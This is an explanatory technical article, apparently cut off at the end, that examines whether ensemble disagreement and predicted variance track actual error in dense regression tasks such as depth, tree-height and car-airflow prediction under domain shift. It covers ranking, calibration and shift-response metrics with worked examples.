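# Whether ensemble disagreement and predictive variance track actual error in dense regression under domain shift

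## What are dense regression, variance maps and ensemble disagreement?

Dense regression means predicting a continuous number at every location of an image, grid or mesh, such as a distance for each pixel of a photograph. Image classification, by contrast, assigns one label to the whole picture, and segmentation assigns each pixel a category. Neural networks now do much of this work, but most give no indication of which predictions are wrong. A variance map addresses this by giving an uncertainty for each location, in the same layout as the prediction. The map is useful only if its values are large where the errors are large, which is hardest to achieve on data unlike the network's training data.

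Estimating depth from a single photograph is the best-known example. Landgraf, Qin and Ulrich (2025), in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models*, call it a dense regression task and stress that geometry alone cannot solve it. Many different scenes could produce the same picture, so a network must rely on regularities in its training data, such as the usual sizes of objects and layouts of rooms and streets. Metric depth, the absolute distance in metres, is especially difficult to estimate because the camera also affects how large things look.

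Estimating tree height from above is a similar problem. Lang, Jetz and colleagues (2022), in *A high-resolution canopy height model of the Earth*, mapped the height of vegetation over the world's land surface in pixels 10 metres wide. Their input was optical images from the Sentinel-2 satellites, which do not measure height. The heights for training came from GEDI, a NASA mission that measures forests with laser pulses but covers at most 4% of the land. The training loss includes only pixels with a laser measurement, but the trained network predicts a height for every pixel. Brandt, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *CHMv2*, later used a depth-estimation model as the basis for a global tree-height map with one-metre pixels.

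The third example uses simulated airflow instead of camera images. Engineers compute the air pressure on a car body with a numerical solver, which is slow, so they train a neural network to approximate the solver's output. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, trained such networks to predict the pressure and friction of the air at each point of a car's surface mesh. The reference values contain no sensor noise, since the same shape and solver settings always give the same pressure.

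### Uses of a variance map

The simplest use is to mask uncertain pixels. When Lang and colleagues dropped the 20% of height estimates with the largest uncertainty, the root mean square error fell from 6.0 to 5.2 metres, but the map was left with holes. In *Uncertainty Quality of VGGT*, Hillemann, Langendörfer and colleagues (2026) masked the output of VGGT, a network that reconstructs a 3D scene from photographs and attaches a confidence map to each result. Removing the least confident points clearly improved reconstructions from VGGT's direct prediction of 3D points, but made little difference to those built from its depth maps, where the confidence values were poor.

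A variance map can also be used to weight repeated measurements. Lang and colleagues processed images from ten dates at each location and merged the resulting heights, weighting each by one divided by its variance. Suppose one image gives 20 metres with a variance of 4 and another gives 26 metres with a variance of 16. The weights are then 0.25 and 0.0625, and the merged height is 21.2 metres, which is closer to the lower-variance estimate than the plain average of 23 is.

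Engineers usually need to know which cases to check. Tangsali and colleagues average the uncertainty over the car body to get one number per design, so that an engineer can run the designs with high uncertainty through the solver again. A map of the same values shows where on the surface more training data might help.

Errors in the map matter more in robotics, because nobody inspects the map before the robot acts on it. *Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) reviews methods for planning with a learned world model, a network that predicts what will follow each action. One method cuts off a simulated sequence of actions once the model reaches situations unlike its training data. Another subtracts the uncertainty from the expected reward, and a third uses a safety filter to block actions whose outcome it cannot certify. A robot with a reliable uncertainty signal could replan, slow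 down or ask for help.

These uses depend on different properties of the variance. Multiplying every variance by ten would change neither which 20% of pixels are discarded nor how the ten dates are combined. But it would greatly affect a robot that stops when its uncertainty exceeds a fixed threshold. That robot also needs its uncertainty to rise when the floor turns slippery. People therefore measure the quality of uncertainty in several ways.

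### How the two signals arise

These methods predate the networks that now use them. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) showed how to estimate uncertainty from a single network trained in the usual way. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed training several networks, each with a variance output. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) combined a predicted variance with the spread between predictions at every pixel of a depth map.

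A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same task. The members share one architecture but start from different random weights and process the training data in different random orders. For each prediction, all members receive the same input. At every location, the average of their outputs is the ensemble's prediction, and the variance of their outputs (or its square root) is the disagreement.

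Ensemble members are expected to disagree more on unfamiliar inputs because training constrains them to similar answers where examples are plentiful, while the differences in their starting points persist elsewhere. However, the calculation does not compare the new input with the training inputs. As Tangsali and colleagues point out, disagreement rises on unfamiliar data only if the members happen to respond differently there.

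Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommended five members as the default. Lang and colleagues trained five, as did Tangsali and colleagues. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that results got worse when each member was trained on its own random resample of the data, which is meant to add variety but contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. The main drawback of an ensemble is the computation it requires, since five members need five training runs and five evaluations of every input. Lang and colleagues reduced the number of evaluations by running one randomly chosen member on each image, so their ten height estimates differ partly because of the member and partly because of the date.

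Monte Carlo dropout uses a single network to imitate an ensemble. Dropout sets randomly chosen units inside the network to zero at each training step to reduce overfitting. People normally switch it off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani left it on and passed the same input through the network many times. Each pass drops different units and so gives a slightly different output. The mean of these outputs is the prediction, and their variance serves as the measure of disagreement. The justification is that a network trained with dropout approximates a particular Bayesian model, so each pass acts as a sample from the networks that fit the data.

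Estimating variance with dropout needs only one training run, but the repeated passes take time. Landgraf and colleagues timed Depth Anything V2, a widely used depth model. Its smallest version took 12.9 milliseconds per image in normal use and 128.4 milliseconds with ten dropout passes. A compromise with a shared encoder and ten separate output heads took 36.5 milliseconds. The size of the spread between dropout predictions depends on how many units the network drops, which is a design choice. Tangsali and colleagues used a version that learns a dropout rate for each layer.

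A variance head works differently, because it needs no second opinion. It is an extra output that predicts how large the squared error is likely to be at each location. In the networks of Yadav, Nascetti and Ban (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for EO Regression Tasks*, which map building height, tree height and biomass from satellite images, the last stage splits into two parallel layers. One produces a map of means and the other a map of log standard deviations. There is no reference map of correct uncertainties to train on. The network learns the variance from the ordinary reference values through its loss function, the Gaussian negative log-likelihood:

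L = (1/N) Σᵢ [ (yᵢ − μᵢ)² / (2σᵢ²) + ½ log σᵢ² ]

Here N is the number of pixels with a reference value, yᵢ is the reference value at pixel i, μᵢ is the prediction and σᵢ² is the predicted variance. The formula omits a constant that does not affect training. The first term penalises a small variance where the error is large. The second penalises a large variance at every pixel, and without it the network could reduce the loss by predicting an arbitrarily large variance everywhere.

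If a pixel's error is 0.5 metres, its squared error is 0.25. A predicted variance of 0.01 then gives a loss of about 10.2, and a variance of 25 gives about 1.6. The loss is lowest, at about −0.19, when the variance is exactly 0.25, because the best variance for a fixed error is the squared error. A network cannot predict each pixel's error, or it could correct it, so it tends to learn the average squared error over pixels that look alike. That average comes from the training data, so a domain shift can invalidate it.

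In practice the network outputs the logarithm of the variance, as Kendall and Gal recommended, because this keeps the variance positive and avoids division by zero. They also noted that pixels with a high predicted variance count for less in training, which reduces the influence of bad reference values. A variance head adds negligible running time. Depth Anything V2 still took 12.9 milliseconds with one in the test by Landgraf and colleagues.

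Some uncertainty maps are not variances. VGGT's training loss multiplies the error at each pixel by a learned weight and subtracts a multiple of the weight's logarithm, so the weights become large where errors are small. Hillemann and colleagues describe this loss as a heuristic, not derived from a likelihood. The resulting confidence map can rank pixels, but it does not give a standard deviation in metres. The depth loss in *VGGT-Ω* (2026) uses the same kind of learned map. For skewed errors, Yadav and colleagues also tried predicting the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles instead of a mean and a variance.

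### Total variance, worked out for one pixel

If every member of an ensemble has a variance head, the two signals add up. With M members, where member m predicts μₘ with variance σₘ² and μ̄ is the average prediction, the total variance at a location is

σ²(total) = (1/M) Σₘ (μₘ − μ̄)² + (1/M) Σₘ σₘ²

The first sum is the disagreement and the second is the average predicted variance. The formula gives the variance of the mixture formed by choosing a member at random and drawing a value from its Gaussian.

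Suppose five members predict the depth of one pixel as 10.0, 10.2, 9.8, 10.4 and 9.6 metres. Their mean is 10.0. The squared deviations are 0, 0.04, 0.04, 0.16 and 0.16, which average to a disagreement variance of 0.08. Some implementations divide by four instead of five, which gives 0.10, a noticeable difference with so few members. If each member also predicts a variance of 0.25, the total is 0.33 and its square root is 0.57 metres. A 95% interval then runs from about 8.9 to 11.1 metres.

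Now let the true depth be 13 metres. The error is 3 metres, and how surprising that looks depends on which uncertainty one reports.

| Uncertainty | Variance (m²) | Standard deviation (m) | The 3 m error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement only | 0.08 | 0.28 | 10.6 |
| Predicted variance only | 0.25 | 0.50 | 6.0 |
| Total variance | 0.33 | 0.57 | 5.2 |

Even using the largest of these measures of uncertainty, a Gaussian would produce an error this large in only about one in five million pixels. All five ensemble members placed the surface between 2.6 and 3.4 metres too close, and their disagreement cannot show an error they share. The variance heads did not detect it either.

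The table also helps in reading the literature, because published "uncertainties" do not always include both parts. Tangsali and colleagues report only disagreement for their ensemble and dropout network, and they warn against reading it as a ready-made error interval. Gal and Ghahramani's original formula adds a constant for noise to the variance over passes, but Landgraf and colleagues leave that constant out. A method can therefore look badly overconfident simply because its reported uncertainty omits one of the two parts.

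### The labels "epistemic" and "aleatoric"

Researchers usually call ensemble disagreement epistemic uncertainty and predicted variance aleatoric uncertainty. Kendall and Gal define aleatoric uncertainty as noise in the observations, which more data would not remove, and epistemic uncertainty as ignorance about the right model, which enough data would remove. Yadav and colleagues attribute aleatoric uncertainty in satellite images to things like atmospheric interference, pixels that mix several surfaces and inconsistent reference values. They attribute epistemic uncertainty to too little training data or too restrictive a model.

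The labels only loosely match the computed numbers. The car simulations contain no noise, but one method that Tangsali and colleagues tested, based on Gaussian processes, still learns a residual variance on them. They interpret this variance as the scale of what the network fails to reproduce, not as randomness in the air flow. Khan and Šiljak add that the boundary between the labels depends on a model's inputs. A floor's friction can be known, but it behaves like noise to a model that cannot identify it from its inputs.

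Researchers disagree about what "epistemic" means. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, gives the example of a learner with only two hypotheses left, one putting a probability at 0 and the other at 1. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between the hypotheses, but close to its minimum if it means the number of hypotheses left. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are each used for several distinct quantities. It also calls misleading Kendall and Gal's statement that epistemic uncertainty increases for inputs outside the training data while aleatoric uncertainty does not. That statement is the main reason to expect disagreement to track error under domain shift, and calling disagreement "epistemic" does not show that it will. The names "disagreement" and "predicted variance"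 avoid this problem because they describe only what is calculated.

### Domain shift, covariate shift and concept shift

A domain shift is any difference between the data a model learned from (the source) and the data people use it on (the target). In the tree-height map, for example, the network's heights for Alaska and northern Canada are based on training examples from farther south, because GEDI takes no measurements north of 51.6 degrees. A domain shift does not necessarily make errors larger. Lang and colleagues compared the network's heights with independent measurements from aircraft and found a root mean square error of 4.7 metres in test areas north of the GEDI range and 8.8 metres in those within it, since errors grow with tree height.

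The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines covariate shift as a change in the inputs while the rule that links inputs to correct outputs stays the same. Tangsali and colleagues trained their car models only on fastbacks, whose roofs slope down to the tail, and then tested them on estate cars. The physics and the air speed stayed the same, so a given shape has the same pressure field whichever set it belongs to.

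In a concept shift, the rule linking inputs to correct outputs changes. *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) describes the pure form, in which the distribution of inputs stays the same. Depth estimation can come close to this when the camera changes. As *Metric3D* (2023) explains, doubling both an object's distance and the focal length of the lens leaves its apparent size unchanged, so a car 10 metres away can look the same size as a car 20 metres away seen through a lens with twice the focal length. *What the Averages Hide* (2026) concludes that a network given only the image cannot tell a near object from a long focal length. If the two images were identical, all five members of an ensemble would repeat their earlier predictions, and their disagreement would stay the same even though the correct depth had doubled.

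A digital zoom can cause this without a new lens. It crops a photograph and enlarges the remainder, so everything looks bigger although the scene is no closer. *Zoom In, Scale Out* (2026) reports that metric depth models respond as if the camera had moved closer.

If the network receives the focal length as an input, a new lens causes only a covariate shift, because the mapping from image and focal length to depth is the same for every camera. Several depth models take the focal length for this reason, and Metric3D converts all images to one standard camera.

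The distinction also breaks down when target inputs lie entirely outside the range of the source data. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual measure of concept shift is then undefined, because the source data don't determine a rule at those inputs to compare with the target's. Their alternative pairs source inputs with target inputs, mostly close ones, and compares the correct outputs within each pair. For the cars, the shift can still be called covariate because the same solver computed every pressure field. For a kind of forest that GEDI never measured, the training data alone cannot show whether the rule has changed.

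## What does it mean for uncertainty to track error, and how is it measured?

A variance map can track error in three ways. It can rank locations correctly, with its largest values where the errors are largest. It can be calibrated, so that a stated standard deviation of 2 metres goes with errors of around 2 metres. And when the domain changes, its values can rise by as much as the errors do. Ranking, calibration and response to shift need separate measures because a method can do well on one and badly on another. Tangsali and colleagues found that how their methods compared depended on which property they measured.

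All the measures compare uncertainty with known errors, so they require test data with reference values. Here, eᵢ is the error at location i (the reference value minus the prediction), and σᵢ is the predicted standard deviation at that location.

### Ranking

The simplest measure of ranking is Spearman's rank correlation. Number the locations in order of absolute error, number them again in order of stated deviation, and take the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Without ties, this equals

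ρ = 1 − 6 Σᵢ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of locations and dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of location i. A value of 1 means that the orders agree completely, and 0 means that they are unrelated. *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning* (2024) calls 0 the worst case, but for a variance map −1 is worse, since the largest errors then carry the smallest variances.

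Sparsification measures how well predicted variance ranks pixels by error. The pixels with the highest variance are removed step by step, and the average error of the rest is computed each time. If the ranking is good, this average falls steadily. *Uncertainty Estimates and Multi-Hypotheses Networks for Optical Flow* (Ilg, Çiçek and colleagues, 2018) applied this test to networks that estimate how far each pixel moves between two video frames. With one of the networks, removing the 20% of pixels with the highest variance halved the average error.

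A steep fall does not prove that the ranking is good, because it also depends on how the errors are distributed. If a few pixels hold most of the error, even a mediocre ranking removes a lot of it. Ilg and colleagues therefore compared each curve with an "oracle" that removes pixels in order of their true error, which gives the lowest curve possible. The area between the two curves is the area under the sparsification error curve, or AUSE. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) gives it in this form:

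AUSE = (1/E(0)) ∫₀¹ [E_σ(α) − E_oracle(α)] dα

Here E_σ(α) is the mean absolute error after removing the fraction α of locations with the largest predicted standard deviations, E_oracle(α) is the mean absolute error after removing the same fraction with the largest absolute errors, and E(0) is the mean absolute error over all locations. A score of zero means that the predicted standard deviations rank the locations perfectly by error.

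Consider four pixels.

| Pixel | Absolute error (m) | Stated deviation (m) | Error ÷ deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.3 | 13.3 |
| B | 3 | 0.4 | 7.5 |
| C | 2 | 0.2 | 10 |
| D | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |

The stated deviations put B before A and get everything else right, so Spearman's correlation is 0.8. Sparsification then goes as follows.

| Pixels removed | Mean error left, by stated deviation (m) | Mean error left, by true error (m) | Gap (m) |
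|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.33 | 2.00 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Each step covers a quarter of the pixels, so the area is 0.33 × 0.25 = 0.083 metres. Dividing by the initial mean of 2.5 metres gives an AUSE of 0.033. Removing pixels at random would leave the mean at 2.5 metres on average and give an AUSE of 0.30, and removing the pixels with the smallest errors first would give 0.60.

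Ilg and colleagues used AUSE to compare ensemble disagreement with predicted variance. They trained on FlyingChairs, a set of synthetic image pairs, and tested on Sintel, which comes from an animated film. The disagreement of eight networks had an AUSE of 0.209. A single network that predicted its own variance ranked the errors much better, at 0.133. An ensemble of eight such networks reached 0.127, so combining the two signals added little. AUSE measures only how well the variances rank the errors, so the comparison doesn't show whether any of them had the right size.

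### Calibration

The four stated deviations above are about ten times too small, but this doesn't affect Spearman's correlation or AUSE, because both use the deviations only to rank the pixels.

Two common measures of size are z-RMS, the root mean square of the error divided by the stated deviation, and coverage, the share of errors that fall inside a stated interval. For a 95% Gaussian interval,

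z-RMS = √[ (1/N) Σᵢ (eᵢ/σᵢ)² ]

coverage = share of locations where |eᵢ| ≤ 1.96 σᵢ

A z-RMS of one means the stated deviations are correct on average, and a higher value means overconfidence. For the four pixels, z-RMS is 10.4 and coverage is zero instead of 95%. Multiplying the stated deviations by 10.4 brings z-RMS to one and puts all four errors inside their intervals. A single factor fitted on held-out data can also correct a real uncertainty map, provided its deviations are wrong by a similar factor everywhere.

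Researchers do not always distinguish ranking from calibration. *Uncertainty Quantification for Image-based Traffic Prediction across Cities* (2023) treats a high Spearman correlation as a sign of a well-calibrated model, but the four pixels show that this inference is unsafe. Hornauer, El-Ghoussani and Belagiannis (2025), in *Revisiting Gradient-based Uncertainty for Monocular Depth Estimation*, use a "normalised uncertainty calibration error" that first rescales errors and uncertainties to a range from 0 to 1. This lets them compare methods whose outputs have different units, but the score would be the same if every uncertainty were ten times too small.

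Coverage and z-RMS can also point to opposite conclusions. Suppose 999 pixels have errors equal to their stated standard deviation and one pixel has an error 100 times its stated standard deviation. Coverage is 99.9%, so the intervals look too wide, but z-RMS is 3.3, so they look much too narrow. Coverage doesn't depend on how far an error falls outside its interval, whereas a few tiny variances can dominate z-RMS. Coverage also relies on the factor 1.96, which is correct only for Gaussian errors.

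Some authors use the variance of eᵢ/σᵢ instead of its root mean square. *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists* (Pernot, 2022) recommends this test for errors whose systematic bias the user has already removed. The difference matters under a domain shift. If a network places every surface 3 metres too close and states a deviation of 1 metre, the ratio is the same at every pixel, so its variance is zero. The z-RMS is 3, which shows that the errors are larger than the stated deviation.

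Good calibration on average can hide large local failures. Suppose the errors in a tree-height map have a standard deviation of 2 metres in half the pixels and 6 metres in the other half, but the map gives a standard deviation of 4.5 metres everywhere. Its z-RMS is almost exactly one and its coverage is about 93%, yet the stated uncertainty doesn't show which pixels have larger errors. Pernot uses "tightness" for calibration that also holds within subsets of the data. To test it, one sorts the locations by stated standard deviation, divides them into groups and computes the variance of eᵢ/σᵢ in each.

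Weather forecasters use a similar measure, the spread/skill ratio. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning weather model, defines spread as the root of the average ensemble variance and skill as the root mean square error of the ensemble mean. It multiplies their ratio by √((M+1)/M), where M is the number of members, because the mean of a small ensemble is imprecise. For five members, this factor is 1.10. Unlike z-RMS, the ratio indicates overconfidence when it is below one. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) argues that matching average spread to average error is not enough to show that an ensemble is reliable.

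Calibration tests need a lot of data. Pernot calculates that about 200 test values are needed to distinguish 90% coverage from the intended 95% with a probability of 0.8, and more than 2,000 to detect a difference of one percentage point. A single image has far more pixels than that, but neighbouring pixels tend to have correlated errors, so they are not independent tests. For this reason, Tangsali and colleagues resampled whole cars rather than mesh points to estimate the precision of their results.

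### Response to a domain shift

A map may rank errors well on both source and target data and still fail to register that all the errors have become larger. Tangsali and colleagues introduced the growth ratio to measure this:

growth ratio = (σ_target / σ_source) / (RMSE_target / RMSE_source)

Here σ is the average stated deviation on each dataset, and RMSE is the root mean square error. If the error doubles from 2 to 4 metres while the average deviation rises from 1.0 to 1.2 metres, the growth ratio is 1.2/2 = 0.6, which means the uncertainty has grown much less than the error.

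Multiplying all uncertainties by a fixed factor does not change the growth ratio, because the factor cancels. In the example, a correction that made the uncertainty right on the source data would leave it too small on the target by a factor of about 1.7. This estimate holds only if the uncertainty falls short by the same factor everywhere. The actual z-RMS can be much higher. In a test on airfoils, Tangsali and colleagues found a growth ratio of 0.70 but a z-RMS of 4.7 after correction on familiar data. The ratio can also make an inaccurate model look better than it is, because its error was already high on the source data and has less room to grow.

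AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well uncertainty separates shifted cases from familiar ones. Each case gets one score, usually its average predicted standard deviation. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen shifted case has a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

Detecting a shift is easier than estimating how much it increases error. AUROC measures only detection, because its calculation does not use the errors. Suppose three familiar images have average predicted deviations of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 metres and three shifted ones have 1.03, 1.04 and 1.05 metres. AUROC is 1, even if the errors on the shifted images are three times as large. On estate cars, the ensemble of Tangsali and colleagues had the best AUROC of their methods, at 0.88, but also the lowest growth ratio, at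 0.82. AUROC would improve if uncertainty rose in northern forests, even though the tree-height network of Lang and colleagues made smaller errors there than elsewhere.

### Why a perfect variance map does not correlate perfectly with error

Even if a variance map is exactly right, meaning that each error is a random draw from a Gaussian with the stated standard deviation, the correlation between the stated deviation and the absolute error is well below one. A pixel with a standard deviation of 5 metres has about a 16% chance of an error below 1 metre. Pernot describes the relation as asymmetric. Large errors should occur only where the uncertainty is large, but small errors can occur anywhere.

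The highest correlation one can expect follows from a short calculation. Write each error as e = σz, where z is a standard Gaussian variable independent of σ. The average of |z| is √(2/π), or about 0.80. Let m be the mean of the stated deviations and v their coefficient of variation, which is their own standard deviation divided by m. Then

Cov(σ, |e|) = √(2/π) · v²m²

Var(|e|) = m² (1 + v² − 2/π)

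The standard deviation of σ is vm. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the Pearson correlation, the ordinary linear kind:

r = √(2/π) · v / √(1 + v² − 2/π)

| Coefficient of variation v | Correlation for a perfect map |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.13 |
| 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.76 |
| very large | 0.80 |

A correlation of 0.5 is therefore close to the ceiling if the stated deviations vary by half their mean, but well below it if they vary by twice their mean. The ceiling can also move when the domain changes. If the source images mix easy and hard regions (v = 1) and the target images are more uniform (v = 0.25), the correlation falls from 0.68 to 0.31 even though the uncertainty map is perfect on both domains.

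Weather forecasters worked out in the 1990s that the correlation between spread and error is limited even for a perfect ensemble. Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, noted that this correlation need not be high, and that it should be higher where spread varies more from day to day. Grimit and Mass, in *Forecasting Mesoscale Uncertainty*, trace the limit of √(2/π) to a 1993 paper by Houtekamer. They model spread as log-normal and report that the standard deviation of its logarithm is typically between 0.3 and 0.5 in real forecasts. That corresponds to v between 0.31 and 0.53, so a perfect ensemble would reach a correlation of only 0.36 to 0.53.

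A low correlation is thus hard to interpret without knowing the highest correlation possible. *Verifying the Relationship between Ensemble Forecast Spread and Skill*, by Hopson, Weiss and Webster, estimated this limit by treating one randomly chosen ensemble member as the truth. For rainfall forecasts over the Brahmaputra basin, the actual correlation was 0.33 at one lead time, where the estimated limit was 0.68, and 0.36 at another, where it was 0.49. The correlations were nearly equal, but the first was about half of its limit and the second about three quarters. *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* (2014) also recommends reporting the correlation relative to its theoretical limit. For a variance map, one can estimate the limit by drawing artificial errors from distributions with the predicted standard deviations and computing the resulting correlation.

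The correlation between deviation and absolute error has a ceiling of 0.80, which falls to 1/√3, or 0.58, for variance and squared error. Spearman's correlation has no fixed ceiling and can approach one when the stated deviations span several orders of magnitude, but at moderate variation it behaves much like Pearson's. Pernot generated 1,000 errors that matched their stated deviations exactly and found a Spearman correlation of 0.49, close to the 0.52 that the formula gives for that dataset's v of about 0.51.

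The correlation can exceed the ceiling, but that does not prove the uncertainty estimates are good. If every error were exactly twice its stated deviation, the correlation would be 1 and the z-RMS would be 2. The formula assumes that errors are random once the deviation is known, which may not hold for the systematic errors that follow a domain shift.

The highest achievable correlation between disagreement and error is lower for small ensembles because their disagreement is a noisy estimate of the true spread. Tangsali and colleagues put the relative uncertainty of a standard deviation at about 35% for five independent Gaussian members and 16% for twenty dropout passes. If five members and the truth all come from the same Gaussian, the best correlation for v = 0.5 drops from 0.51 to 0.40. *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* (2026) reports a related weakening in operational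 weather forecasts, which appeared even in experiments that excluded model error, and proposes a correction. Pernot warns that judging calibration may be unrealistic with fewer than ten members.

### Pooling pixels, images and time steps

Pooling pixels from different scenes can create a positive correlation that exists in none of them. Suppose an indoor photograph has three pixels with predicted standard deviations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 metres and errors of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 metres. An outdoor photograph has predicted standard deviations of 4, 5 and 6 metres and errors of 6, 5 and 4 metres. Within each photograph the ranking is reversed, so the Spearman correlation is −1. Across all six pixels, the Spearman correlation is +0.54 and the Pearson correlation is +0.89.

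The pooled correlation correctly reflects that the uncertainty is higher for the outdoor photograph, which has larger errors. But using that uncertainty to mask bad pixels within a photograph would discard the best ones. The pooled correlation may also reflect only distance, because errors in metres tend to be larger for objects farther away. An uncertainty map that repeated the predicted depth could then score well. Hopson and colleagues tested a comparable baseline for rainfall, a statistical model that predicts the error from the amount of rain forecast. On one of their measures, it did slightly better than the ensemble's spread at short lead times and slightly worse at long ones.

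Lead time has the same effect, because weather forecasts become less accurate and ensemble spread grows as they extend further ahead. *Ensemble methods for neural network-based weather forecasts* (2020) therefore computes the correlation separately for each lead time. Otherwise, an ensemble could score well just because its spread grows with lead time, even if its spread were no larger on days that are harder to forecast.

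Most recent papers on depth avoid pooling. Xiang, Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Modeling Uncertainty Degree for Monocular Depth Estimation*, compute Spearman's correlation within each image and then average over images, and Hornauer and colleagues do the same with sparsification curves. Tangsali and colleagues compute Spearman's correlation over the mesh points of each car, but they compute AUSE by removing whole cars. Their AUSE therefore measures how well uncertainty identifies the cars with the largest errors, whereas the AUSE of Ilg and colleagues measures how well it identifies the pixels with the largest errors, so the two values are not comparable.

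The uncertainty of quantities computed from a whole map, such as the drag on a car or the average height of a forest, needs a separate test. It depends on whether errors at different locations cancel, which a variance map does not show. Suppose a forest map has 10,000 pixels, and the height error at each has a standard deviation of 5 metres. If the errors are independent, the error in the average height has a standard deviation of 5/√10,000 = 0.05 metres. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.1, that standard deviation rises to about 1.6 metres, roughly thirty times as much.

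An ensemble can avoid this problem, because one can compute the quantity from each member's complete map and take the spread of the results. When Tangsali and colleagues did this for drag, the standard deviation was 15 to 22 times larger than under the assumption of independence. It still did not reliably identify the cars with the largest drag errors, although the same ensemble ranked errors on the surface of the car fairly well. Good results per pixel therefore don't guarantee good results for images or derived quantities, and each needs to be reported separately.

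### The dispute over AUSE and Spearman

Xiang and colleagues argue that AUSE is unsuitable for comparing models because it mixes the quality of the uncertainty estimates with the accuracy of the predictions. Their AUSE is not divided by the average error, so a model with smaller errors tends to get a lower AUSE even if its uncertainty estimates rank those errors no better. They recommend Spearman's correlation instead. As part of their evidence, they compare one of their own models with LDU, an earlier method, on indoor (NYU) and driving (KITTI) scenes. The table adds AUSE divided by RMSE, a rough approximation of the normalised version.

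| Model and dataset | RMSE (m) | AUSE (m) | AUSE ÷ RMSE | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues, NYU | 0.48 | 0.153 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| LDU, NYU | 0.40 | 0.126 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Xiang and colleagues, KITTI | 2.55 | 0.235 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| LDU, KITTI | 3.08 | 0.326 | 0.11 | 0.67 |

The two models have almost the same Spearman correlation on each dataset, but the more accurate one always has the lower AUSE. Both models also have a higher Spearman correlation on KITTI, yet their AUSE in metres is worse there. Dividing AUSE by RMSE removes most of the disagreement between the two measures. The models become nearly equal on NYU, and uncertainty now ranks errors better on KITTI than on NYU. The objection therefore applies mainly to AUSE in metres. The sparsification plots of Ilg and colleagues already used normalised errors.

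Spearman's correlation is not fully comparable between datasets either. Depths reach 80 metres in KITTI and 10 metres in NYU, so the uncertainty probably varies more within a KITTI image, which raises the highest correlation attainable. Some of the difference between 0.31 and 0.68 may come from the scenes rather than the models.

AUSE is useful because it takes the size of the errors into account. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* notes that it penalises misranked large errors more heavily than Spearman's correlation does. If the error of pixel A in the earlier example were 40 metres instead of 4, Spearman's correlation would still be 0.8, but AUSE would rise from 0.033 to 0.27. That difference matters to anyone who wants to remove the worst pixels. Hornauer and colleagues kept AUSE and added the area under the random gain, which measures the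 improvement over removing pixels at random. For an ensemble of eight depth networks trained on video without reference depths, the gain in RMSE was negative, so random removal would have worked better.

Pernot (2022), in *Confidence curves for UQ validation*, objects to using the oracle as the reference. A variance map matches the oracle only if its stated deviations rank all the pixels in the order of their errors. Random errors almost never follow that order, so even a map with exactly the right deviations has an AUSE above zero. He recommends simulating errors from the stated deviations and comparing the real sparsification curve with the simulated one. If the errors stay in metres, the comparison also shows whether the uncertainty is the right size. Pernot tried this on predictions of diffusion in materials, where the stated deviations were about 1.4 times too large. After another group's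 calibration method corrected their average size, the real curve was no closer to the oracle, but its distance from the simulated curve had fallen from 9.5 to 1.5.

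## In theory, when do disagreement and predicted variance match the error?

Disagreement depends only on the members' predictions, whereas error also depends on the truth. At any location, the members' average squared error exactly equals the squared error of their mean prediction plus the disagreement variance. Krogh and Vedelsby gave a short proof in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1994). The result is known as the ambiguity decomposition because they called disagreement "ambiguity".

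### The ambiguity decomposition

Let y be the true value, eₘ = y − μₘ the error of member m, and e = y − μ̄ the error of the ensemble mean. A member's error is the error of the mean minus that member's deviation from the mean:

eₘ = e − (μₘ − μ̄)

Squaring both sides gives

eₘ² = e² − 2e(μₘ − μ̄) + (μₘ − μ̄)²

Now average over the members. Deviations from a mean always add up to zero, so the middle term disappears:

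(1/M) Σₘ eₘ² = e² + (1/M) Σₘ (μₘ − μ̄)²

The last term is the disagreement variance. The proof assumes nothing about how the members were trained or how their errors are distributed.

In the earlier depth example, five members placed a surface at 10.0, 10.2, 9.8, 10.4 and 9.6 metres when its true depth was 13 metres. Their squared errors are 9.00, 7.84, 10.24, 6.76 and 11.56, which average to 9.08. The squared error of the mean prediction is 9.00 and the disagreement is 0.08, which add up to the same 9.08.

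Solving for e² gives the squared error of the mean as the average member error minus the disagreement. For a given average member error, more disagreement means a more accurate ensemble, which is why averaging several networks improves predictions. Disagreement can work as a warning sign only if the average member error grows by more than the disagreement does.

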